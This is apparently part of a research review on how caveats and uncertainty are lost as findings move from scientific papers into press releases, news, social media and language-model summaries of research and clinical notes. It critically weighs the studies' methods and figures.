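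*Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022) extends the comparison to full papers. It covers 1.1 million matched pairs and uses the same certainty model, so it is not fully independent. Findings from abstracts again sounded slightly less certain in the news, but findings from limitations sections sounded more certain. Researchers put many of their caveats in limitations sections, so a study of abstracts alone can miss much of the loss. Researchers may also word the same finding more cautiously there than elsewhere, which would make almost any news version look overstated.

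### How both results can hold

The two groups can score the same change in opposite directions. Suppose a paper reports that drinking wine "is associated with" cancer and a newspaper writes that it "might increase" the risk. The newspaper's claim is two levels higher on the Cardiff group's original scale because it suggests a cause, but its certainty score may be lower because it contains "might".

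The result also depends on whether researchers count increases in certainty or average all the changes. Wührl and colleagues compared 800 matched pairs of findings and found that certainty differed in 60% of them. The news story or tweet was more certain than the paper in 33% of pairs, which leaves about 27% where it was less certain. A researcher who counted only increases would report that a third of the findings were exaggerated, while one who averaged the scores might find hardly any change.

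A claim can also become broader while its certainty stays the same. In the same data, news stories made findings more general in 42.5% of pairs and more specific in 28.5%. For tweets, the figures were 67.4% and 16.5%. These rates are probably too high for science news as a whole, because Wührl and colleagues excluded pairs with almost identical wording. But that exclusion doesn't as easily explain why findings became broader more often than narrower.

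In one pair printed by Pei and Jurgens, the news version of a claim added a hedge and dropped an exception. The abstract reported that Kenyan runners kept the oxygen supply to their brains stable during a 5-kilometre time trial, "but not during an incremental maximal test". The news version said that they can keep it stable, left out the exception, and added that this "may contribute to their success" in long races. The added "may" would lower a certainty score, but the missing exception would not affect it.

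The two groups also analyzed different parts of news stories. The Cardiff group looked for caveats anywhere in a story, including quotations. Pei and Jurgens removed paragraphs containing quotations, because scientists often express doubts about their own work there. They also kept only the words after phrases such as "suggests that", which discards the hedge in "suggests". Both steps probably made the news look more certain than it was, so they can't easily explain why the news scored lower. But they mean the score leaves out many of the caveats the Cardiff group counted.

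The Cardiff group studied health research in the UK press, while Pei and Jurgens covered many sciences in 273 US outlets and adjusted for field. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a language model rated claims in papers from a range of journals as strongest in the formal sciences and weakest in the humanities and social sciences. Because fields differ in how cautiously their papers state claims, a result from health news may not apply to coverage of mathematics or engineering.

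### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In more recent comparisons, press releases also tend to claim more than papers, but the measures are less direct. *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases* (Eagle and Sherry, 2026) examined 61 university releases about chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease linked to repeated blows to the head. It adapted the Cardiff group's categories into a list that gives words such as "causes" and "increases" 2 points, "suggests" 1 and "associated" 0. Each text's score is the average number of points for the listed words it contains. Releases averaged 0.96 and abstracts 0.74, and 39 of the 61 releases scored higher than the corresponding abstracts.

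The list omits "may", "might" and "could", so "may cause" scores the same as "cause". The method also ignores negation, so a caveat such as "there is no proof" scores the full 2 points. The release with the largest gap contained just one listed word. These problems affect abstracts as well as releases, so the average difference may still be real. But the individual verdicts of "severe spin" are unreliable. Eagle and Sherry didn't examine news stories.

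*Communicating astrobiology and the search for life elsewhere* (Albergaria, Russo and colleagues, 2025) compares papers, press releases and news stories about research on extraterrestrial life. The stories came from six newspapers in five countries between 1996 and 2024. Speculation about conditions suitable for life appeared in 23% of papers, 48% of releases and 57% of stories. Speculation that life exists elsewhere appeared in 15% of papers, 23% of releases and 47% of stories. Of the releases that speculated about the existence of life, 62% attributed the speculation to the researchers who wrote the paper.

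Albergaria and colleagues counted even cautious statements, such as that a planet "may be habitable", as speculation, so more speculation doesn't necessarily mean fewer caveats. Newspaper readers, unlike astronomers, need to be told why a small planet at the right distance from its star is interesting.

A paper on the planets around the star TRAPPIST-1 lost a scope condition as it was reported. The paper concluded that, among the planets in that system, two were "the most likely to be habitable". The press release left out the comparison and said that two planets were "most likely to be habitable". *The Guardian*'s headline that day called them "very likely habitable". The paper had only ranked the planets against their neighbours, so its conclusion could still be true if none of them was likely to be habitable.

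## Experiments with press releases, readers and people who pass messages on

News stories contain caveats more often when the press release does, but only an experiment can show whether the release is the cause. Researchers have varied the wording of press releases, headlines and social media posts about the same research, and have also studied what happens to a message when people retell it to one another.

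### A randomized trial with nine press offices

The Cardiff group ran the largest of these experiments. For *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams, Challenger and colleagues had nine UK press offices send them health-related press releases just before publication. They randomly assigned 312 releases to four arms.

For 64 releases, the researchers suggested changes to align the headline and main claims with the evidence. They suggested words such as "may" or "associated with" if the study had found only a correlation, and a plain causal claim if it was an experiment, so alignment could remove a hedge as well as add one. For 79 releases, they suggested a sentence about whether the study could show cause and effect, which for correlational studies was an explicit caveat. Another 80 got both kinds of suggestion. The 89 in the control arm got only an irrelevant synonym, such as "drink"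 for "beverage".

The press offices could refuse the researchers' suggestions. They accepted 59% of the suggested statements about causation, 60% of the changes to main claims and 41% of the changes to headlines. Because of these refusals, and because many drafts in the control arm were already cautious, the arms differed less than planned. In the arms where the researchers suggested a statement about causation, about 40% of releases contained one, compared with 17% in the other arms.

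Adams and colleagues therefore analyzed the 2,257 resulting news items in two ways. The first analysis compares the arms as randomized, whatever the press offices did with the suggestions. The second, called "as treated", compares releases by the wording journalists saw, regardless of arm. It is more sensitive but has the same weakness as the earlier observational studies.

| | As randomized: with / without suggestions | As treated: with / without the wording |
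|---|---|---|
| News headlines that matched the evidence | 56% / 52% | 60% / 32% |
| Main claims in news that matched the evidence | 62% / 60% | 67% / 39% |
| Stories with a statement about causation | 15% / 10% | 20% / under 1% |
| Releases with news coverage (aligned claims) | 55% / 55% | within 2 points |
| Releases with news coverage (statement about causation) | 53% / 56% | 66% / 52% |

Only the 4-point gain in headlines was statistically significant when the arms were compared as randomized, and even that result is fragile. The gain came from the arm that got both suggestions, where 62% of headlines matched the evidence, compared with 49% in the arm that got only the alignment suggestions and 52% in the control arm. Press offices changed only 9 of the 144 headlines in the two arms that got alignment suggestions, which is very few to explain a 4-point difference across all the news.

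The other three positive conclusions depend on the as-treated analysis: the main claims in news follow those in the release, stories pick up caveats from releases, and caveats bring more coverage. The conclusion that stories pick up caveats is the most believable, since journalists work from releases and almost never included a statement about causation when the release had none.

The third conclusion is doubtful. If a statement about causation raised the chance of coverage from 52% to 66%, coverage should have been about 3 points higher in the arms with suggested statements, because the share of releases containing one was 23 points higher there. Coverage was instead 3 points lower. That difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that caveats attract journalists. The trial also gives only limited reassurance that caveats don't reduce coverage. Its confidence interval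 allows for a drop of about 5 points in the arms with suggestions, and since the suggestions added a statement to fewer than a quarter of releases, the drop per added statement could be several times larger.

The form of a caveat seems to affect whether it reaches the news. When a release about a correlational study worded its claims cautiously, 64% of the main claims in the news were cautious too. When the release had a separate caveat about causation, only 20% of stories included one. This fits the idea that a limit is more likely to survive as part of the claim than in its own sentence. However, 34% of main claims in the news were cautious even when the release's were not, so journalists also hedge without prompting. These figures also come from the as-treated analysis.

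The trial failed to separate its arms, but this was partly good news. In 2014 and 2015, fewer than 10% of these offices' releases about correlational studies contained a caveat about causation. More than 30% of the drafts they sent to the trial did, before they received any suggestions. Press officers evidently can include a caveat when they want to, although offices that volunteer for such a trial may be unusually willing.

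### What readers make of a caveat

Writers might leave out caveats because they expect readers to ignore them or to get bored. Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) tested both possibilities in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*. In their first experiment, people recruited online read nine short science stories. Some stories had no caveat, some ended with a general one about the need for more research, and some also gave a specific reason why more research was needed. Readers then rated, from 0 to 100, either how confident the researchers seemed or how interesting the story was.

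The general caveat lowered the researchers' apparent confidence by 14 points and the specific one by 19. Neither changed interest by as much as half a point. Other groups of readers found the stories with caveats just as easy to understand.

The interest question may not have been sensitive enough to detect a change, so in a later experiment Bott and colleagues used full press releases on topics they expected young adults to find either appealing or dull. Interest differed by 10 points between the two kinds of topic, but by 0.2 points between releases with and without a caveat.

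Another of the experiments used nonsense caveats. In a story about testosterone and empathy, for example, the phrase "one caveat to the findings" introduced a report of increased activity in a region of the brain, which doesn't limit the finding. These caveats still lowered the researchers' apparent confidence by 6 points. Bott and colleagues conclude that a caveat is worth including even if most readers won't understand it. But the result also means readers can become more cautious without learning what to be cautious about. That may be enough for a news story about an early finding, but not for an exception such as "unless there is evidence of compromise", which is useful only to readers who know when it applies.

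The experiments made it easier for caveats to have an effect, because the caveat usually came at the end, directly before the question, and participants had to click through the whole story, whereas many newspaper readers stop earlier. Bott and colleagues also asked participants how confident the researchers seemed, not whether the participants themselves believed the finding or would act on it.

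Dropping a single qualifying word seems to have less effect on readers. In an experiment by Clelland and Haigh, 101 adults saw 18 real health headlines in one of three versions: the original, such as "Plasma Therapy Helps Critically Ill Covid-19 Patients", the same headline in the past tense ("Helped"), or one with "some" before the patients. Readers of the original versions estimated that the treatment would work for 54% of the people described. Adding "some" lowered that estimate to 50% and ratings of importance from 5.4 to 5.3 on a scale from 0 to 7. The past tense made no significant difference to either measure, so using it probably won't signal to readers that a result came from one particular sample.

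The estimate of 54% also shows that readers didn't think the unqualified headlines applied to everyone. They may already discount health news, in which case restoring "some" would make little difference. They would learn more from a number, since "some" could mean 5% or 95%.

### Why interest, coverage and sharing can come apart

Results on sharing seem less favourable to caveats. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) analyzed 2.16 million posts about research by 888,000 users of Twitter, now X, in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*. They scored how uncertain each post sounded, using a language model trained on human ratings of scientific statements. For the same user, posts that sounded one standard deviation more uncertain got about 4% fewer retweets after adjusting for length, emotional wording and other features, or 2% fewer without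 the adjustment. Users whose posts were generally more uncertain, by the same measure, got about 10% fewer.

The scores were a crude measure. Stavrova and colleagues had people rate 100 posts, half with the highest scores and half with the lowest, and these ratings correlated only 0.42 with the model's scores. Choosing extremes normally makes a correlation look stronger, so agreement on ordinary posts was probably worse. Random errors tend to make a relationship look weaker, so the true difference may be larger than 4%. But the analysis can't establish cause, because even the same user may hedge mainly when posting about weaker or duller findings.

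An experiment with 292 people used ten posts, each in two versions written by ChatGPT, one expressing certainty and the other uncertainty. People were less willing to share the uncertain versions (by 0.22 standard deviations), trusted them less (0.39) and expected their followers to be less interested in them (0.21).

The two versions differed more than a text usually does before and after editing. One post said that a recent study "unequivocally demonstrates" that a probiotic "significantly enhances" the absorption of protein. The other said the study "suggests" the probiotic "might potentially enhance" it. Without a neutral version, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the hedging and how much from the hype.

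Both sets of results could be right, because finding a story interesting, covering it in the news and sharing it are different things. Bott and colleagues asked readers how interesting they found a story. People who share a post also have to consider what others will think of it, and they partly vouch for it. In the sharing experiment, trust, usefulness to followers and interest to followers each predicted willingness to share. A hedge could therefore make someone less willing to share a story without making it less interesting to them.

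Editors have to choose among press releases competing for the same space. Bott and colleagues simulated this with 29 journalism students, who spent 40 minutes in a mock newsroom judging which releases deserved a story. Neither a strongly worded caveat nor a hedged headline changed their choices. The students did mention caveats or the need for more research when rejecting some releases, but they cited audience size, novelty and general appeal far more often. A study this small could miss a modest effect, and experienced editors might judge differently.

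The two studies also used different types of caveat. Bott and colleagues mostly added a sentence after the claim, while Stavrova and colleagues changed the wording of the claim itself. Someone sharing a story can overlook a sentence at the end more easily than the words "might potentially" in a short post.

Retweeting can also make caveats rarer without anyone deleting one. A retweet copies the original text exactly, including any hedges. But if people share hedged posts less often, the most widely read posts will contain fewer hedges than posts overall.

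### Paying writers for attention

Writers who want clicks or shares may adjust their text to get them. Serra-Garcia (2025), in *The Attention–Information Tradeoff*, hired 149 freelance writers to summarize research on cancer, sleep, vaccines and climate. Each summary had a headline and a short description. All the writers received the same material, including the abstract and a press release, but the condition for earning a $5 bonus varied by group. One group earned it if a reader answered questions about the research correctly, another if a reader chose to read more, and a third if a reader thought the summary would be among the most shared.

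Independent coders, who didn't know which bonus each writer had been offered, divided the 595 summaries into separate pieces of information and checked them against the source.

| Bonus for | Accuracy | Clicks | Virality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate pieces of information per summary | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Summaries that gave details of the sample | 48% | 39% | 34% |
| Readers' correct answers about the sample | 51% | 38% | 38% |
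| Readers who chose to read more | 20% | 25% | 24% |

The writers who competed for attention left out accurate details and used the space for new material that made the topic seem relevant, often by addressing the reader directly. They didn't make more false statements about the research, so a check for factual errors would have missed most of the change.

Details of the sample, which often show how widely a finding applies, declined somewhat more than accurate information in general. With the bonus for clicks, accurate information fell by 14% and mentions of the sample by 19%. With the bonus for virality, they fell by 19% and 29%. This suggests some selective loss, although Serra-Garcia didn't test whether the difference was statistically significant.

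The incentive to attract clicks can't be the main reason for the missing details, since more than half of the summaries left them out even when writers were rewarded for accuracy. Between 50% and 72% of the people who read those summaries thought that doctors officially recommended the dietary changes and rocking beds in the studies, when the evidence was preliminary and no such recommendations existed. Readers of summaries written for clicks were somewhat more likely to hold such beliefs and to intend to act on them.

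Readers who clicked saw the full material, so they could recover what the summary had left out. On average, this offset part of the loss. Readers' overall score on questions about the research was 62% with the accuracy bonus, about 3 points lower with the click bonus and 6 points lower with the virality bonus. But at least three-quarters of readers didn't click, and they were the ones left with a wrong impression.

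### Messages that people retell

In a transmission chain, one person passes a message to a second, who passes their own version to a third, and so on. Frederic Bartlett introduced the method in his 1932 book *Remembering*, using texts ranging from Native American folk tales to descriptions of sporting events. Detail disappeared as people retold the texts, and their existing knowledge affected what they remembered. Bartlett was studying memory in general, but later researchers have used his method to study messages about risk.

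Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, studied 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read media articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, then discussed it with the second person in an open conversation. The researchers identified 61 pieces of information across all the conversations and tracked each one from person to person.

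In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the second person and 3 reached the last, all in distorted form. People also added 7 new pieces, 2 of which survived to the end. Losses were heaviest in the first two steps. After that, each piece had about a 20% chance of disappearing at each step, so applying that rate to the whole chain would underestimate the early losses.

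The chance that information disappeared did not differ significantly between the researchers' categories. This is only weak evidence against selective loss, because the experiment wasn't designed to compare caveats with main claims, and with 15 chains it could have missed a moderate difference.

### Whether alarm or reassurance survives

The researchers classified each sentence in the triclosan messages by its attitude to the chemical. Reassuring sentences disappeared faster than alarming ones, so the alarming share grew along the chain. Losing caveats therefore doesn't always create a false sense of safety. It makes people too lax when the main message is reassuring and the caveat is a warning, but too cautious when the main message is a warning and the caveat is that something is safe at normal doses.

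The speakers' own opinions partly explain which statements survived. They tended to drop statements that conflicted with their view, so those who thought triclosan dangerous tended to leave out the reassuring ones. The correlation was modest (0.25), but most participants were worried about triclosan. Listeners then shifted their views a little under halfway towards the balance of the message they heard, which influenced what they passed on.

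Moussaïd and colleagues put these two steps into a computer simulation. When everyone in the simulated chain was worried, even a perfectly balanced message became alarming. When everyone started out neutral, random changes could still push the message to either extreme. If the simulation is right, alarming messages have no built-in advantage, and a chain of people who think a hazard is harmless should make a message falsely reassuring. The state people are in may also matter, since *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* found that stress weakened the amplification of risk.

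In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) had people pass written messages along 14 chains. The first person in each chain read articles with 21 positive and 21 negative statements, either about nuclear energy, which people tend to dread, or about food additives. The messages about nuclear energy became significantly more negative along the chain. Those about food additives did not, but seven chains per topic may have been too few to detect a smaller shift. People who knew more about a topic passed on less negative messages.

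Jagiello and Hills also tested whether seeing the source again would help. They split each chain at the sixth person, and in one branch that person saw the original articles again as well as the latest message. In that branch, 20% of statements were distorted instead of 61%. But the nuclear messages were still far more negative than at the start, and not significantly less negative than in the other branch. Returning to the source can therefore make a retelling more accurate without making it more balanced, at least when the reader has just seen a one-sided version.

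In some other experiments, reassuring messages spread more easily than warnings. *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments* had people in a network send each other "safe" or "danger" signals about a possible disaster. Safe signals spread faster than danger signals, even when the safe signals were false. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* ran a similar experiment over several rounds. False safe signals spread further than true warnings in the first round, but the true warnings spread further after that. Participants in both experiments chose between ready-made signals and had no text to shorten, so the results are about which message people choose to send and don't show which parts of a message survive.

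## Tests of language models that summarize research and clinical notes

Researchers can give a language model the same text many times, change one sentence of the instructions and compare every summary with its source. They can do this only roughly with people who retell a message, and not at all with journalists. Even so, the rates at which models drop caveats vary widely between tests, largely because researchers count different things.

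### What faithfulness and completeness scores miss

The most common test of a summary is faithfulness, or whether the source supports the summary's content. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025), three people compared each sentence of a summary with the source and marked factual errors. The faithfulness score is the percentage of sentences without an error.

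Annotators check whether the source supports each sentence in a summary, so they don't penalize omissions. If a model summarizes NIST's password rule as "Services must not make users change passwords periodically", the summary scores 100%, even though it omits the exception for compromised passwords. A model can therefore raise its score by dropping a complicated caveat that it might otherwise have misstated.

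Completeness scores start from the source instead. Min and colleagues list its key facts, short statements that each contain one piece of essential information, and score a summary by the percentage of them that a reader could infer from it. Leaving out the password exception lowers the score by 10 points if it is one of ten key facts, the same as leaving out any other, and doesn't affect the score if it isn't on the list.

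The list therefore decides which caveats count. Min and colleagues studied summaries written by people to see what kinds of information matter in each type of text, and they discarded any candidate fact that fitted none of these categories. The five categories for medical papers are research findings, descriptions of disease, experiments, treatment and prevention. None is for limitations or side effects, so a caveat gets onto the list only as part of something else. (News articles and interviews do have a category for counterarguments.)

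Completeness scores measure omissions that faithfulness scores don't. On English texts, three commercial models from 2024 averaged 87% for faithfulness and 53% for completeness. Gemma 2, a smaller model from the same year, also scored 87% for faithfulness but only 37% for completeness. Newer models have replaced all four models. The scores don't measure how many of the missing facts were caveats. To calculate a selective-loss ratio, someone would have to label each key fact as a caveat or a main claim.

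An evaluator can also ask about caveats directly. The checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has six questions on certainty, including whether a summary overstates a conclusion by leaving out words such as "may" or "suggests". A summary that omits the password exception could still pass all six, because the questions concern certainty and attribution.

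### How Peters and Chin-Yee counted broad claims

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for summaries that claimed more than their sources. They collected 4,900 summaries from 10 models. Of these, 4,300 summarized the abstracts of 200 papers, half from leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 summarized full medical articles.

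The coders called a text's conclusions "generalized" if they included a generic sentence (such as "parental warmth is protective"), the present tense (which can make a result from one sample sound generally true), or a recommendation. They called the rest "restricted". A third coder checked 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.79 to 0.95). Wührl and colleagues' annotators agreed far less about how general a finding was, but tense is much easier to recognize than how broad a claim is.

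Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts had generalized conclusions. Most of the models generalized more often than that when they summarized the same abstracts. The researchers tried up to three prompts, or instructions to the model. One simply asked for a summary, one told the model to work "step by step", and one told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Asked for accuracy |
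|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | not tested | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |

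The paper reports that three models overgeneralized in "26–73%" of cases, figures obtained by subtracting the abstracts' 20% rate from the models' rates. It also describes Llama 3.3 as 39 times as likely as the abstracts to generalize, but 39 is an odds ratio. The share of texts with generalized conclusions was 20% for the abstracts and 89% for Llama 3.3, about four and a half times as high.

Peters and Chin-Yee also counted summaries that narrowed a broad conclusion, which were much rarer. But 80 of the medical abstracts had restricted conclusions and only 20 had generalized ones, so models had four times as many chances to broaden as to narrow. With the plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 80 (60%) and narrowed 3 of the 20 (15%), a clear bias toward broadening. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed hardly any bias, broadening 14 of the 80 (18%) and narrowing 3 of the 20 (15%). ChatGPT-4.5 was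 also fairly balanced, broadening 33% and narrowing 25%. These comparisons are rough because only 20 abstracts had conclusions that could be narrowed.

The paper concludes that newer models tended to do worse. Llama 3.3 and ChatGPT-4o did much worse than their predecessors, but ChatGPT-4.5, the newest GPT model in the test, did better than GPT-4 Turbo. All ten models are now out of date, so their ranking is of little use for choosing a model today.

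### The comparison with human summaries

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical specialists describe new research for clinicians. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The specialists' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles.

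The figure of nearly five is an average over very different models. The paper's regressions give odds ratios of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Half of the 600 summaries came from three runs of the same ChatGPT-4 test, so a different mix of models would have changed the average. The specialists are also a demanding comparison, as Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge, because they have less reason than press officers to promote a result.

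News coverage of the study left out some of these limits. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings, "in an analysis of 4,900 summaries". The comparison with experts covered only the 600 summaries of medical articles, and none of those came from Llama.

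### Whether the coding measures wording or meaning

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that the study measures changes in wording but doesn't show that they mislead anyone. Abstracts in elite medical journals are unusually cautious, and readers expect a summary to explain what a result means, as a paper's discussion section does. The study can therefore count a summary as an error for saying what most readers would reasonably infer.

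The study's figures support part of this objection. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the changes by type for the four older models, and in all eight combinations of model and prompt, they count exactly as many newly generalized summaries as summaries that moved from the past to the present tense. The main measure therefore seems to depend on tense, although many of these summaries also changed in other ways. In Clelland and Haigh's experiment with headlines, changing the tense made no significant difference to readers.

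The paper also prints nine randomly chosen examples, which vary in how much the meaning changes.

| Subject | Abstract | Model's summary | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-loss surgery | "was associated with" less cancer | "is associated with" less cancer | Tense |
| Coffee | "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats | "does not significantly increase" them | Mostly tense |
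| Diabetes after pregnancy | Each healthy factor "was associated with" lower risk | Each healthy choice "significantly lowers" risk | A correlation became a cause |
| Blocked leg arteries | A procedure "could be performed successfully" | It is an "effective treatment option" | Feasibility became effectiveness |
| Mediterranean diet | Results "supporting the use" of the diet | It "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" | Support became a preference |

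The first two changes and the one about herpes are unlikely to mislead anyone. The changes about diabetes and leg arteries alter the study's claims, but the paper prints only one sentence from each text, so another part of the abstract may support some of the new wording. The other examples fall in between.

Peters and Chin-Yee discuss the most serious case separately. An abstract concluded that weekly dulaglutide at either of two doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. That sentence omits the doses, the duration, the comparison with placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index, and it adds a claim about safety that isn't in the quoted conclusion.

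Grawitch is therefore right that the rates don't show how many summaries were misleading. The number could be lower, but it could also be higher, because a summary that left out dulaglutide's doses and duration but stayed in the past tense would count as restricted. Utrecht University, where Peters works, announced the study under the headline *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, but the coding can't separate exaggeration from a harmless change of tense.

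His point about the purpose of summaries is weaker, because the *Journal Watch* writers also explained research to readers who wanted to use it, and they didn't broaden the conclusions significantly. In safety guidance, an exception is often part of the instruction, so a reader who wants only the practical message still needs the exception.

In a follow-up study, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) found that laypeople judged generic scientific claims more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still. Scientists may therefore write a generic sentence without realizing how broadly others will read it. Clelland and Haigh compared different wordings rather than different groups of readers, so the two results don't conflict.

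### When a possible diagnosis becomes definite

Clinical notes allow a more direct test, because doctors mark uncertainty with fairly standard phrases. Du and colleagues built their benchmark from 1,200 hospital documents, 200 of each of six types, including radiology findings and discharge diagnoses. Software extracted 9,184 pairs of a medical condition and a phrase such as "possible" or "no evidence of".

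Du and colleagues gave the documents to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b. Each model wrote a short handoff summary for the next clinician and a plain-language version for the patient. In a second run, a "guarded" prompt also told the models to use only information from the source, keep its level of detail and not "convert uncertain or hedged statements into definite statements".

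| | Clinician summary: plain / guarded prompt | Patient version: plain / guarded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions that survived | 50–55% / 59–68% | 33–48% / 37–51% |
| Same level of uncertainty, if the condition survived | 43–46% / 56–63% | 34–39% / 43–48% |
| Definite statement, if the condition survived | 38–42% / 24–29% | 43–45% / 34–40% |
| More uncertain than the source, if the condition survived | 2% / 2% | 1–2% / 1–2% |

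With the plain prompt, the models preserved the level of uncertainty less than half the time and turned about two in five of the phrases they kept into definite statements. They rarely made a phrase more uncertain. If we treat each condition as a main claim and its level of uncertainty as the caveat, the selective-loss ratio for the clinician summaries is 0.43 to 0.46.

BERTScore, a general measure of similarity that compares the meanings of words in two texts, changes little with these differences. It rose from 85% for Gemini's plain summaries to 86% for its guarded ones, while the share with the right level of uncertainty rose from 46% to 63%.

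The models seem able to recognize uncertainty, so their failure probably has another cause. When Du and colleagues gave Gemini single phrases and the definitions of the five levels, it chose the right level 78% of the time. They suggest that models put brevity and fluency ahead of conveying uncertainty. This fits the idea that a summarizer drops whatever it isn't penalized for omitting, but nobody has tested it directly.

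The benchmark's errors make the exact rates unreliable. Two of the researchers checked 891 pairs and found that the software had extracted 82% correctly. The paper also lists some phrases inconsistently. "Suspicious for", for example, means "probable" in one list and "possible" in another, so a summary could be scored as changing the level of certainty when its meaning had not changed. The four outcomes Du and colleagues measure add up to only 84–93% of the surviving conditions, and the paper does not explain the rest.

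The level for certain absence, such as "no pneumonia", creates a larger problem. It contains about a third of the pairs, and Du and colleagues don't report results by level. They also don't explain how they identified the level in the new text. If they searched for the same phrases as in the source, they would have missed a correct sentence such as "We did not find pneumonia", because "not" alone isn't on their list for absence. They could have counted such sentences as definite statements that the patient has the disease. This would inflate the rate most in the patient versions, where models reword more.

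The guarded prompt also helped less than the table suggests. It kept more conditions in the summaries, and each one could be misstated as certain. Of all the phrases in the source, 15–17% became definite in clinician summaries with the guarded prompt, down from 19–23%. Newer models have since surpassed all three of those tested.

### Why asking for accuracy hurt and asking for hedges helped

In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion (odds ratio 1.90). In Du and colleagues' study, the guarded prompt helped every model on both tasks. The results most likely differ because the guarded prompt describes the error it is meant to prevent, while the accuracy prompt, "Do not introduce any inaccuracies", doesn't mention scope or tense. Given that prompt, a model can turn "was" into "is" without treating the change as an inaccuracy.

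Another test supports this explanation. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase scientific findings and added three instructions one after another. Without these instructions, the models made findings more certain 1.4 times as often as they made them less certain. Telling the models to preserve the meaning, and then also not to add unsupported content, left this ratio at 1.4. Adding the third instruction, to preserve the degree of certainty, lowered it to 1.0. But about 40% of the paraphrases still changed in certainty, compared with 51% without any of the instructions, so the third instruction mostly balanced the increases and decreases in certainty.

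That explains why a vague instruction might not help, but not why it made summaries worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that a warning against inaccuracy may make inaccuracy more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, but they say this is untested. A simpler possibility is that the instruction produced longer summaries. The analysis counted a summary as generalized if any of its conclusions was, so longer summaries had more chances to qualify, and it didn't adjust for length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, generalized less when asked for accuracy.

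The studies also measured different errors. A summary can keep every "may" and still change "patients in this trial" to "patients". Researchers would need to try both prompts on the same models and texts to separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the measure.

Results also conflict on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend 0 for important work. Belem and colleagues found that every model changed the certainty of claims more often at a temperature of 0, mostly by making them more certain. A setting that keeps conclusions in the past tense may therefore not help preserve hedges.

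### Rewriting the same text repeatedly

Belem and colleagues used 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports, half of which contained a word or phrase marking uncertainty. Models paraphrased the sentences, rewrote the scientific ones in the style of a newspaper and simplified the medical ones for patients. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged which version of each sentence sounded more certain. People disagree a lot about this, but the model's judgments correlated better with the average human judgment (0.47) than a typical individual's did (0.34).

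Certainty changed in 38–64% of the scientific paraphrases and 44–75% of the newspaper versions. Most models raised it more often than they lowered it. Two did both about equally often on scientific text, and one of these, Llama 3.3, lowered the certainty of medical sentences more often than it raised it. The same judge found a change in only 24% of real news sentences about the same findings, but the comparison is loose because journalists worked from more than one sentence and had other aims.

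Ghafouri and Ferrara saw certainty both rise and fall, possibly because tentative sentences have more room to gain certainty and confident ones have more room to lose it. Belem and colleagues found that the increases and decreases don't cancel out. For scientific text, four of the five models made 50–75% of the least certain sentences more certain, and 20–50% of the most certain ones less certain.

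Each model then paraphrased its own output until it had rewritten the text five times. Most of the change in scientific sentences came in the first rewrite, while changes in medical sentences kept accumulating in one direction. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the medical sentences more certain after one rewrite and 40% after five. If every rewrite had made 20% of the remaining sentences more certain, the figure after five would have been 67%. We would expect this slower rise if some hedges are more prominent than others and survive repeated rewriting.

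*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) also found that distortion accumulates when a model's output becomes the next input, mainly in chains of translations. Controlling the temperature and using a more restrictive prompt reduced the distortion. However, the study tracked errors in content, which can miss the loss of a hedge such as "may".

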